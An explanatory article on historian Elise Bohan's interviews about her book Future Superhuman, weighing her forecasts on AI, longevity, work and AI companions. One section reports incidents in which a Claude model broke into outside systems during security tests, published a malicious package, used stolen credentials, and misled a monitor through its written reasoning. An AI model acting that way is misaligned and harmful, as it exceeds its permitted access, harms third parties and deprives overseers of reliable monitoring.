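# Elise Bohan's interviews and media appearances about Future Superhuman

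## Who Elise Bohan is and where she discussed the book

Elise Bohan is an Australian historian of transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Her first book, *Future Superhuman: Our Transhuman Lives in a Make-or-Break Century*, came out in 2022, while she held a research post at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it she argues that what happens this century will determine whether intelligent life from Earth flourishes or disappears, and that people will need much more technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), to get through it. Between April 2022 and February 2023 she presented that argument on a New Zealand radio programme and several podcasts, to an online bookshop and a futurists' club, and in a debate with a columnist who opposed it.

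### A historian's training

Bohan earned a master's in English and then a doctorate in macrohistory at Macquarie University in Sydney. Macrohistory, or Big History, is the study of history on the largest scale, from the origin of the universe to the human future. Her supervisor was David Christian, the historian who coined the name "Big History". Works in this field normally end with a forecast, which most historians would consider outside their job. This partly explains why Bohan, who trained as a historian, was on the radio discussing the next eighty years.

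Macquarie awarded Bohan the doctorate in 2018. Her 414-page thesis, *A history of transhumanism* (2018), traces what she calls proto-transhumanist thinking from the Scientific Revolution to the late twentieth century, then covers the first modern transhumanist movements. In the last part, "Why transhumanism matters", she argues that transhumanist ideas and technologies are already fundamental features of the modern world, and that people should take them very seriously because they could greatly shape the human future. *Future Superhuman* has more in common with that part than with the history before it.

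In the abstract of her thesis, Bohan describes it as the first book-length history of transhumanism, and many of the hosts and editors who introduced her in 2022 and 2023 repeated her claim. The claim refers to the thesis rather than *Future Superhuman*, which is about jobs, sex, ageing and machines.

### What she means by transhumanism

Her clearest short definition on record comes from a radio interview, which the New Zealand public broadcaster wrote up as RNZ's *Elise Bohan* (2022). She dated the modern movement to about 1990 and named three people: the philosopher Max More, the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil, and Marvin Minsky, one of the first AI researchers. What they had in common, she said, was a wish to use science and technology deliberately to get past the limits of biology and "to become more and other than human". (The date does not conflict with the thesis, where she keeps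 the modern movements apart from their much older forerunners.)

She then contrasted transhumanism with humanism. She said humanists use the cultural tools of education, higher learning and the arts to draw out the better side of human nature. Transhumanists, in her account, accept those tools but see that gene editing and AI now exist too, and ask, "why not figure out how far we can push this?" She gave RNZ modest examples: eliminating single-gene disorders such as cystic fibrosis, tackling cancer and slowing ageing.

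So far the two outlooks share an aim and differ over the means. The phrase "other than human" does not fit that description very well. A person without cystic fibrosis is still a person, and a humanist can welcome the cure without changing philosophy. The definition therefore covers both repairing human bodies and eventually replacing them with something else, and a listener could easily agree to the first without realizing that the definition includes the second. Bohan added that not every intervention is a good one and that people could turn some technologies into weapons.

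Mary Harrington, a columnist at the British online magazine UnHerd, debated Bohan in January 2023 and defined transhumanism more strongly than Bohan had on radio. In a working definition that she hoped Bohan would broadly accept, Harrington (2023) said that transhumanism gives human nature no special cultural or political status and holds that using technology to improve on it is morally necessary as well as legitimate. Bohan's radio definition did not include this moral duty. But in a written interview, Booktopia's *Read a Q&A with Elise Bohan, author of Future Superhuman* (2022), she said that adding more intelligence to the global system was necessary as well as exciting, because people have too many complex problems and too little capacity to solve them. Her argument there is more about survival than about what anyone owes to human nature, but it is somewhat closer to Harrington's definition.

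### The Oxford post

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a multidisciplinary research centre at Oxford, in 2005. Its staff studied large questions about humanity's prospects, above all existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses those prospects. The institute closed in April 2024, according to Live Forever Club's *Elise Bohan*, an entry in an online longevity directory. That was a little over a year after the last event described here.

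Bohan joined Oxford as a Senior Research Scholar in October 2021, according to London Futurists, a group that holds talks on emerging technology and hosted her the following May. The group listed her research interests as AI ethics, the history of philosophy, evolutionary macrohistory and transhumanism. She had been at Oxford for only about six months when the book's publicity began, so she had presumably written much of it before she arrived.

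The post still shaped how people presented her. UnHerd's *The transhumanism debate* (2023) described her as an "Oxford University AI ethicist". UNSW Press' *Future Superhuman*, the publisher's page for the book, quotes a reviewer who thought her place at the institute might make her one of the people best able to assess the road ahead. Both descriptions are partly fair, since AI ethics was among her listed interests. But her degrees are in English and history, and she told Booktopia that her interest in AI came from learning how fast computing power grows. Her statements about AI are best read as a historian's judgement of long trends, not as reports of her own technical work, though she made them in the company of people who studied the risks full time.

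### The book

NewSouth, the trade imprint of UNSW Press in Sydney, published *Future Superhuman* in 2022. A late-May blog post, disassociated's *Future Superhuman, our transhuman future by Elise Bohan* (2022), gives the publication month as May, so the RNZ interview took place just before the book was published.

Bohan said she wrote *Future Superhuman* because it was the book she wanted to read. She had hoped that the historian Yuval Noah Harari would go further into transhumanism in *Homo Deus*, his book about the human future, but she found his mentions of it "fairly cursory". She also thought people needed better guidance, because she felt that the old expectations about work, dating, having children and the search for purpose were breaking down. She told Booktopia that the cause was "a major evolutionary transition" in which technology is changing what it means to be human.

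The book covers more than its title suggests. Its subjects, according to UNSW Press, include automation and its effects on livelihoods and "dating and mating careers", longer lives, AI friends and lovers, women no longer having to go through pregnancy, falling birth rates and the spread of digital minds. The last two chapters are "The Future of Sex" and "The End of Having Babies". These topics, rather than existential risk, probably explain much of the media interest.

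In its blurb, the publisher predicts that "we're going to invent and perhaps even merge with some of that technology". London Futurists circulated a version with advice instead, that people "urgently need to" do so. Bohan herself combined the two when she called superhumanity, her name for a state far beyond present human abilities, "the likely (and most sustainable) direction to aim for". But evidence that a direction is likely does little to show that it is worth aiming for.

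The advance praise came mostly from people close to the subject, so it was not independent review, though that doesn't count against the book. Russell Blackford had written a book on radical enhancement. Rob Brooks, who wrote *Artificial Intimacy*, was a professor at UNSW, whose press published Bohan's book. Anders Sandberg, Bohan's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, said *Future Superhuman* was the book he wanted to give to friends who asked what transhumanism really was.

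### Where she spoke

Bohan made at least eight appearances to discuss these ideas in the ten months from late April 2022. The appearances differ a good deal in how hard the other participants challenged her and in how much of what she said can be quoted.

Two of the outlets published her words as text. RNZ interviewed her on its *Sunday Morning* programme and then posted an article that mixes long direct quotations with paraphrase and once misspells her surname as "Bowen". Booktopia, an Australian online bookseller, asked her ten questions and published her answers in full. Its text is more reliable, but the interview is gentler, as one would expect from a company that sells the book.

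London Futurists scheduled its webinar with Bohan for 23 April, then moved it to 7 May because she was unwell. Viewers could pay £2.50 to join on Zoom, where they could ask questions and vote on other people's, or watch for free on YouTube.

Bohan's podcast appearances began in the northern autumn, and in about September she was a guest on *Wild*, hosted by the Australian writer Sarah Wilson. Chartable's podcast listing, *ELISE BOHAN*, reproduces Wilson's description of the episode. Wilson was clearly uneasy and wanted to know why nobody had consulted the public before "the train took off". According to her description, they also discussed the effects on men and on dating, and Bohan gave a timeframe for AI to overtake human intelligence, which Wilson does not repeat there.

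In October, Bohan made the first of two appearances on a British show hosted by Luke Robert Mason. He introduced the episode, in FUTURES Podcast (2022), as a conversation about adopting a transhumanist worldview, the make-or-break century and what is worth preserving about humanity. It ran for 1 hour 34 minutes, according to Metacast's podcast directory entry, *Future Superhuman w/ Elise Bohan* (2022). Six weeks later, the philosopher John Danaher interviewed Bohan for his hundredth official episode, Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Past and Future of Transhumanism* (2022). He said they had discussed the book in some detail, including "some of its more controversial claims".

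OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight days after Danaher's episode. Bohan's first six appearances came before the release, when most listeners had never used a capable chatbot, and only the two live events of 2023 came after it.

Bohan faced a declared opponent only once, in her debate with Harrington on 19 January 2023. UnHerd asked whether transhumanism was a utopian vision or a dystopian nightmare, printed Harrington's opening remarks the next day and posted a video on its site on 27 March, also titled *The transhumanism debate* (2023). Four weeks after the debate, Bohan was on stage at Kings Place, a London arts venue, for FUTURES Podcast's *Our Superhuman Future w/ Elise Bohan, Prof. Steve Fuller & Anders Sandberg* (2023). Fuller is a sociologist of knowledge at the University of Warwick who has written several books on "Humanity 2.0". Mason introduced all three guests as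 transhumanists, so any disagreement was among people sympathetic to the idea. His timed list of topics puts the effect of AI on human identity at 15 minutes, the next topic at 38 minutes and existential risk at almost 53 minutes. The recording came out on 31 July and lasts 1 hour 33 minutes, according to its directory entry, Metacast's *Our Superhuman Future w/ Elise Bohan, Prof. Steve Fuller & Anders Sandberg* (2023).

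| Date | Outlet | Format | Length | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2022 | RNZ, *Sunday Morning* | Radio interview | Not stated | Article with long quotations |
| 7 May 2022 | London Futurists | Webinar with audience questions | Not stated | Organisers' advance notice |
| 20 June 2022 | Booktopia | Written Q&A | Ten questions | Full text |
| About September 2022 | *Wild with Sarah Wilson* | Podcast interview | Not stated | Audio; host's description on Chartable |
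| 10 October 2022 | FUTURES Podcast, episode 66 | Podcast interview | 1 hr 34 min | Audio; host's description |
| 22 November 2022 | Philosophical Disquisitions, episode 100 | Podcast interview | Not stated | Audio; host's description |
| 19 January 2023 (video 27 March) | UnHerd | Live debate with Mary Harrington | Not stated | Video; Harrington's opening remarks in print |
| 16 February 2023 (released 31 July) | FUTURES Podcast, episode 70 | Live panel with Steve Fuller and Anders Sandberg | 1 hr 33 min | Audio; timed list of topics |

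### Her writing in 2023

Bohan also returned to the subject in her essay *The transhuman era* (2023), which the Australian literary magazine Griffith Review published on 2 May 2023. The essay describes a summer's day in England the year before. Thinking about AI, she looked up from her computer at the plane trees outside her office and wondered, close to tears, whether she had less than ten years to live. She writes that she had long expected a world full of AI but had felt protected by "the buffer of a couple of decades". If her memory of the season is right, this happened during the book's publicity, after the RNZ interview and before the autumn podcasts, and it may explain any differences between what she said in April and in October. The magazine's summary of the essay, on its contributor page *Elise Bohan*, likens the story of the transhuman era to old creation myths, with destruction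 on one side and a kind of salvation, digital immortality, on the other.

She also seems to have continued the argument with Harrington. Fairer Disputations' *Going, Gone* responds to Harrington's book *Feminism Against Progress*, apparently from 2023. Bohan very probably wrote the response, because the site has an author page for her, *Elise Bohan*, and the reviewer mentions having taken on the role of guide to the future. The reviewer praises Harrington as a diagnostician of modern unhappiness but finds her less useful on what to do next, and admits to "clutching at straws trying to say anything that might actually help" when playing the guide.

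## Why she calls this a make-or-break century

Bohan's book covers dating, babies and jobs, but one argument about the century connects these topics. She made it most fully in a radio interview with RNZ in April 2022. She starts from the premise that people are "very limited ape-brained creatures" whose minds suit a Palaeolithic environment, the Stone Age world of small hunting and gathering groups. She thinks such minds cope badly with anything on a global scale, including diplomacy.

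People with those minds have had nuclear weapons for about seventy years, and she thinks they "got very lucky" to survive the Cold War. She does not expect that luck to hold as they add two more dangers: advanced AI, and engineered pathogens that are cheap to make and could cause pandemics far worse than Covid-19. Her best example of human failure is climate change, which people did not act on early. She concludes that they lack "the knowledge or the brain capacity" to steer such a complex civilisation for much longer. They therefore need more intelligence, and she expects technology to supply it.

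Her idea of success is less obvious. She told Booktopia that the superhuman direction is the one to take if people hope to preserve what they love most about humanity, which she listed as "sentience, intelligence, exploration, curiosity, and innovation", without including human beings themselves. In an earlier essay, *On becoming posthuman*, Bohan (2019) predicted that "barring any major setbacks" people would either become superhuman or develop posthuman life that would supersede them. So the century could presumably end with no humans left and still count as a success on her terms, though many people who hear "make or break" would assume otherwise.

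### How long luck lasts

Her point about luck is correct but incomplete. If the chance of a civilisation-ending disaster is 1 per cent every year, the chance of surviving one century is about 37 per cent, and of surviving three centuries about 5 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving one century is about 90 per cent. These figures are illustrations, as Bohan gave none in either interview. A constant risk makes disaster almost certain eventually, but it doesn't make this century more dangerous than any other. Her argument therefore depends on the risk rising now, which is why the pathogens and AI matter so much to it. It also depends on something bringing the risk down again, and she looks to AI for that too.

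Climate change is an odd choice for Bohan's best example, because scientists understood the problem, and a good part of the remedy, long before governments did much about it. Governments mostly failed to agree on who should pay, and a cleverer adviser can't make them follow its advice. Better technology can still make agreement easier by reducing how much they would have to pay. Bohan hoped that AI would speed up the discovery of new drugs and materials and lead to new methods of farming and manufacturing. But she also mentioned geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, which would need the kind of global diplomacy she thinks people are bad at.

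### AI as electricity

Booktopia asked Bohan what the biggest misconception about AI was. She called killer robots the stock answer and said she worried more that people fail to see how general the technology is. They picture a "cute chatbot like Siri", or a program that makes strange art. She compared AI to electricity and expected it to spread through trade networks, research centres, hospitals, homes and transport until it was "so omnipresent that it's almost invisible".

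The comparison to electricity works well for breadth but badly for danger, because electricity doesn't make decisions. On RNZ, Bohan worried about machines that are more capable than people in many domains and often make decisions "in a way that doesn't match human cognition". She said people could not fully reverse-engineer such machines to learn how they reach their answers, and that releasing anything of the kind "comes with inherent dangers".

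In RNZ's paraphrase, her overall view is that AI could be the best or the worst thing that ever happened to us. Her two descriptions are more worrying together, because a system that nobody fully understands is harder to live with in every hospital and trade network than in one laboratory.

### "Every model that we have"

Bohan told Booktopia that she had wondered what would happen when computers became smarter than people. She said that "every model that we have" points to a big paradigm shift of that sort this century, but she did not name a model. In 2019 she had made the weaker claim that "many experts" predict machines will one day far eclipse people, and had quoted one of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines as complex as humans "within the next century". On RNZ she said that information technologies generally go through booms and busts while overall progress stays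 steady or accelerates.

Her "models" are therefore probably extrapolations of computing power and similar trends. If so, they provide less evidence than "every" suggests, because forecasts that extend the same curve are not independent. More computing power also doesn't settle what machines will be able to do with it. Bohan allowed in her next sentence that the shift might not happen, and argued that AI would transform research and communication anyway.

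Bohan's conclusion has held up better than her support for it. By May 2026, the AI developer Anthropic was using its model Claude to write more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. An Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, as Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills adds that Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. But more than seventy years of the century remain, and Bohan's forecast is much harder to dismiss now than it was in 2022.

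### Musk and Bezos, or elected leaders

Bohan told RNZ that she would rather have people like Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos in charge of some of this than Jacinda Ardern, Scott Morrison, Boris Johnson, Angela Merkel or any other world leader. Her reason was that the technologists have "some robust understanding of what they are unleashing". As a hedged comparison, this is plausible, because the head of a large technology company probably did know more about AI in 2022 than the prime minister of New Zealand.

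But if someone knows more, that is a better reason to ask for their advice than to let them decide. The people who bear the risk also need some way to remove whoever is taking it, and voters can remove a political leader but not the owner of a company. Merkel had already left office when Bohan spoke. Australian voters removed Morrison less than a month later, Johnson's party forced him out that summer, and Ardern resigned the following January.

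Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence, much of it unflattering, about how well developers understand what they are releasing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one of the company's reports, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and they did. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the online library that supplies most add-on code for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

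In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it no longer accepted that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real, but this changed the model's behavior little. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It found no single root cause, and its tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

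One of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the attack as well. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning misled it by describing the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

None of this refutes Bohan's comparison, since Anthropic could run these experiments and no prime minister could. Its newer models also did better. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two later models. But the researchers had not been closely tracking the fault they call biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and they discovered only afterwards that it had become less common. This suggests they have some understanding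 of their models, though "robust" seems too strong a word for it.

Prime ministers can also employ people who run experiments, so the choice was never really between Musk's knowledge and Ardern's. The British government's AI Security Institute, for example, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

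Incentives are a further problem. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen mostly unnamed sources, reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models, and that some fear executives will choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and mentioned delays to a recent model. But Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, made a similar complaint under his own name. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). If he is also right that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", the people who understand the systems best are building them despite their worries.

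A single careful company may not change much either. Hours after the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute over safety limits, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Which technologist is in charge also matters a great deal. A safety report summarised by Axios gave Anthropic and OpenAI As and Bs in several areas, but found that Musk's xAI lacked commitments to safety monitoring and had shown no evidence of more than minimal safety research.

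Bohan's doubts about politicians have some support. In June 2026, investors and executives were asking for rules to replace "ad hoc" government decisions about access to the strongest models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), though many of them had money at stake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also complained that policy is "moving very slowly". But Amodei, who fits Bohan's description of an informed technologist about as well as anyone does, wants governments to do more, and The Next Web reported that he called for binding regulation.

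### More intelligence, or slower AI

The most doubtful part of Bohan's case is her argument that human weakness means we need more intelligence. If people manage powerful technology badly, they have reason to look for help. They also have reason not to rush AI, the most powerful technology yet and one of the dangers Bohan lists, because the people building it have the same Palaeolithic brains as everybody else.

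Her main argument for choosing between the two is that standing still is unsafe. She told RNZ that people cannot "sit on this level of advanced technology indefinitely". Delay does carry this risk, and the earlier figures give a rough idea of its size. Waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point if the yearly risk from everything except AI is 0.1 per cent, and by nearly ten points if it is 1 per cent. Delay is worthwhile if the extra decade of safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than that.

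Someone who thinks AI carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and that ten years of careful work would halve that risk, should therefore wait in the first case and would be roughly indifferent in the second. This calculation leaves out people who would die during the wait from diseases AI might have helped to cure, whom a transhumanist would want to count. Bohan gave neither interviewer an estimate of either risk, so her premise about human limits doesn't support one course over the other.

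She may also have thought that slowing down was unrealistic. If progress is steady or accelerating whatever anyone does, people can only decide how to use what arrives. Events in 2026 suggest this is partly right. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September it was preparing a broad release, with the strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers. By then both OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to win over investors before going public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

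Companies can evidently slow down alone, at least for a while. A longer slowdown would probably require their rivals to slow down too, and Anthropic now says it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to the pace of development. Such an approach would need the kind of global cooperation that Bohan thinks human brains handle badly. This seems to be the best reply she could give, though she did not give it in either interview.

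A middle course would be to build specialised systems that could not run a company or break into a database. These might provide many of the benefits she listed, such as new drugs and materials. Her comparison with electricity suggests that she expected one general technology to provide them all.

### A story with two endings

In the passage from her 2023 essay on Griffith Review's contributor page, Bohan compares her story to "religious tales of transcendence" and creation myths because it is about an "omniscient, omnipresent" force with intelligence far beyond our own. She also called AI "omnipresent" when she compared it to electricity. Her quotation marks around "salvation" in the essay suggest that she was keeping some distance from the idea.

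The make-or-break forecast's weakness is that it allows only two outcomes, though its resemblance to a myth doesn't make it false. The publisher's blurb offers a superhuman future "or, if we blunder, extinction". It leaves out less dramatic possibilities, such as AI staying useful but limited for decades, or civilisation recovering from a disaster that kills millions of people. A critic in The New Atlantis, writing about earlier books on human enhancement, called this style of argument a "rhetoric of extinction" and thought it deeply flawed. The label fits the blurb better than it fits Bohan's answers to Booktopia, where she allowed for a future without the big shift.

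Bohan's moment of fear at the office window also bears on whether to build AI quickly. She writes that she was thinking about AI that day, not cancer, a car accident or nuclear war. On the radio that April, she had described AI as one danger among several and also as the remedy. By the summer, it was the danger that frightened her most. If that fear was justified, much of the near-term risk comes from the remedy itself, and the case for building it quickly is considerably weaker than it sounded in April.

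## What she predicted for bodies, work and relationships

Bohan expected people to adopt many of the technologies in her book despite being repelled by them at first. Most of her forecasts about medicine, jobs and companionship depend on this view, which she explained to RNZ with historical examples.

### From aversion to acceptance

Bohan expected reversing ageing and living longer than 100 or 120 years to provoke strong reactions, and maybe protests, before a "quite rapid transition to acceptance". She said attitudes to other technologies had changed in the same way. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), antibiotics and Caesarean sections would have struck some of our ancestors as extreme and "perhaps inhuman". Stem cell research was "a huge bioethical debate" in the early 2000s, but hardly anybody minds it now. If someone had described people crossing the road without looking up from a pocket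 supercomputer twenty years ago, listeners "would have said, that sounds abhorrent".

However, she chose technologies that people had already accepted. Her examples show that aversion can fade, but not how often it does, because they leave out technologies that people kept rejecting, such as human reproductive cloning. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of babies. The UN General Assembly called for a ban on human cloning in 2005, and nearly thirty years after Dolly no mainstream clinic offers it. Acceptance can also turn into aversion. The inventor of lobotomy shared a Nobel Prize in 1949, but within a few decades doctors had almost entirely given up the procedure.

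Her own examples are also weaker than they sound. The aversion to the iPhone is imaginary, since customers queued for it in 2007. The stem cell dispute faded partly because researchers learned to make similar cells from adult tissue, which reduced the need for the embryos that critics wanted to protect. IVF can still cause a political fight. When Alabama's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that frozen embryos count as children under a state law on wrongful death, several clinics stopped IVF treatment until legislators intervened.

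A better generalisation might be that people accept an intervention once it works, is reasonably safe and helps somebody they can picture. Cloning doesn't meet those conditions, but IVF does, and a treatment that kept 80-year-olds healthy probably would too. Bohan may therefore be right about ageing, even though her list doesn't show it.

Many people objected to IVF because of the method, and that sort of objection can fade with familiarity. But objections to very long lives are often about consequences, such as who would pay for pensions and whether people in senior jobs would retire, and these would grow as more people took the treatment. Nobody can test her forecast yet. Jeanne Calment, who had the longest verified life, died in 1997 at 122, and no available treatment lets people expect to live that long.

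AI offers an earlier test of her pattern. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025. Yet 69 per cent said AI would weaken the bonds between people, and 64 per cent thought it would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves, though one might expect them to be the first to relax.

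People evidently use things they distrust. Bohan's pattern treats growing use as a sign of growing comfort, but so far people have used AI more without becoming more comfortable with it. Comfort may come later, though phones and social media have been around longer, and Australia still barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms in December 2025.

### Hype, disappointment and driverless cars

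Her other generalisation is that each information technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a plateau. Excitement peaks too early and pessimism follows, but new curves keep starting, so overall progress looks fairly smooth. This makes her forecasts hard to refute, because a late technology can always be said to be in its pessimistic phase. But she did give reasons for the delays, saying that technical problems turn out to be harder than they looked and that "you can't overhaul institutions overnight, you can't overhaul human habits overnight".

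Her example was self-driving cars, which she said existed in 2022 but which nobody could yet release "on all kinds of conditions and all kinds of roads".

Alphabet's Waymo, the largest American robotaxi service, has grown a great deal since then. It reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*), and it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California had 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to state data analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

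Her caveat still holds. The cars work within set zones, and Waymo kept them off freeways for more than two months in 2026. Between July and September, its remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. The cars carried no passengers for nearly half of those miles. But reported collisions, which include any contact, however minor, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record.

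Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue a more general version of Bohan's point about institutions. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by its capabilities. One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans".

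Waymo's record supports only part of this. California's regulator did have to approve the company's expansion, and did so in August 2026, but the remote help suggests that the technology was also a limit. Kapoor and his co-authors were announcing a new organisation to study such bottlenecks, so they have some stake in their being important.

Bohan's two interviews differ on how fast change will come. On RNZ she allowed for slow institutions and stubborn habits. Two months later she compared AI to electricity and told Booktopia that AI would end up "changing everything about our world in short order". Electricity did change nearly everything, but factories took decades to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same comparison to opposite effect in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which cites electricity as a technology that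 can transform the world and still be "normal".

### Which forecasts anyone can check

Bohan gave no dates for the forecasts below, and she described most of them as a "rise" or "decline" without saying how large. She also gave no way to test them, so the last column offers a reasonable test for each.

| Forecast in 2022 | Where | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-seamless language processing soon | RNZ, in paraphrase | Machines still misreading ordinary conversation years later |
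| AI friends and lovers | RNZ and Booktopia | Very few users |
| AI as a help in aged care | RNZ | Hard to say |
| Much faster drug discovery | RNZ | Drugs reaching trials no sooner than before |
| Preventative, precision and personalised medicine | Booktopia | Hard to say |
| Decline of nine-to-five work | Booktopia | Full-time jobs as common as ever |
| Economic growth decoupled from human labour | Booktopia | Output per hour rising at its usual pace |
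| A universal basic income that countries can afford | RNZ | No surge in wealth to pay for it |
| Continued fall in global fertility | Booktopia | A level or rising birth rate |

### Talking machines and AI friends

Bohan's forecast about language technology came true fastest. She said the technology was "already pretty good" and would play "an incredible role in human companionship". OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months after the RNZ interview, and people now routinely hold long conversations with machines.

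The size of that role depends on the definition. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27 per cent of American adults online had used AI for social or emotional purposes in the past six months. This includes people who used a chatbot only to amuse themselves. Of these users, 31 per cent considered their chatbot a friend (about 8 per cent of all adults online) and 9 per cent had used one for romantic chat (about 2 per cent of all adults online). Among the same users, 59 per cent would rather talk with friends and family, and 11 per cent with AI.

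Other surveys find much higher rates of AI romance. The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* reports that 19 per cent of American adults have chatted with an AI that simulates a romantic partner. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* reports that 15 per cent of adults aged 18 to 30 who are dating, engaged or married do so regularly. Some of the gap must come from the questions, since many more people will have ever tried something than have done it in the past six months, and the Wheatley sample is young. The two higher figures are also not fully independent, because several of the Wheatley report's authors hold posts at the Institute for Family Studies. There are clearly more AI lovers than most of RNZ's listeners would have expected, but the surveys disagree on whether they are common.

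Teenagers and students may be a better guide to where this is going. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion. About 93 per cent also had at least one strong friendship in person. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 per cent in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was medium. So far, AI companions seem to be a fairly unremarkable addition to most young people's social lives.

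Bohan plainly thought this companionship would be good for people, but the evidence is mixed. In the Elon survey, 77 per cent of users said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, and only 6 per cent said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with other people. But Gault reports that young people with AI companions were lonelier, and the Wheatley Institute found that people who used romantic chatbots had less stable relationships. Neither survey can show whether these problems came before or after the chatbot use, and people who are lonely or unhappy in a relationship have an obvious reason to try a chatbot. More Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*).

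Her hopes for aged care are harder to judge. In the Elon survey, 14 per cent of online Americans aged 65 and over were companion users, compared with 38 per cent of those aged 30 to 49. But an online panel probably misses most people in care homes. One respondent, whose age was not stated, was isolated by poor health and relied on AI to meet social needs, which is close to the use Bohan had in mind.

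### Medicine

Bohan told RNZ that AI would "massively accelerate the pace of drug discovery". One of the most advanced cases is rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that the company Insilico Medicine found with AI. In 2025 Insilico and its collaborators published a mid-stage trial of 71 patients in China. After twelve weeks, average lung capacity had risen in the group on the highest dose and fallen slightly in the placebo group. A trial that small and short can't establish whether a drug works, and regulators normally want a much larger one before they approve it.

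The result is encouraging, but one drug isn't enough to show that discovery in general has sped up. The result also shows why faster discovery may not mean faster cures. Kapoor and colleagues use this problem as an example. AI may well find candidate drugs sooner, but trials still take years because of regulation and the need to check safety. They think the useful next question is how to make testing quicker, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. In her RNZ forecast, Bohan discussed discovery but not trials.

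Personalised medicine was already growing when Bohan predicted its rise, so the forecast was safe. In at least one striking success since then, doctors in Philadelphia in 2025 treated a baby with a rare metabolic disorder using a gene-editing therapy they had designed for him alone. Such treatment is still far from routine, and Bohan never said how common it would have to become for her prediction to count as correct.

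### Work and basic income

Bohan predicted that AI systems would take over finance and corporate administration and produce "so much more wealth". Governments would then redistribute some of it, making a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) "actually tenable", and people would no longer need a nine-to-five job.

Fast economic growth alone would not confirm the first link, because companies' spending on AI also adds to growth. Building a data centre raises output that quarter even if the machines inside never do anyone's job.

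A better test is output per hour worked, which should rise unusually fast for years if growth is coming to depend less on human labour. AI may take a long time to raise it, as electricity did, so a slow start wouldn't refute her. But she told Booktopia that AI stood to generate "almost unfathomable levels of economic growth", so matching the American computer boom wouldn't be enough to prove her right. In that boom, which began in the mid-1990s, output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year for roughly a decade.

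Another relevant measure is workers' share of income, which should fall if machines generated more of the income, or if profits rose for any other reason. The American share has been declining since about 2000, long before chatbots were very useful. A further fall would therefore fit her forecast without showing that AI had caused it.

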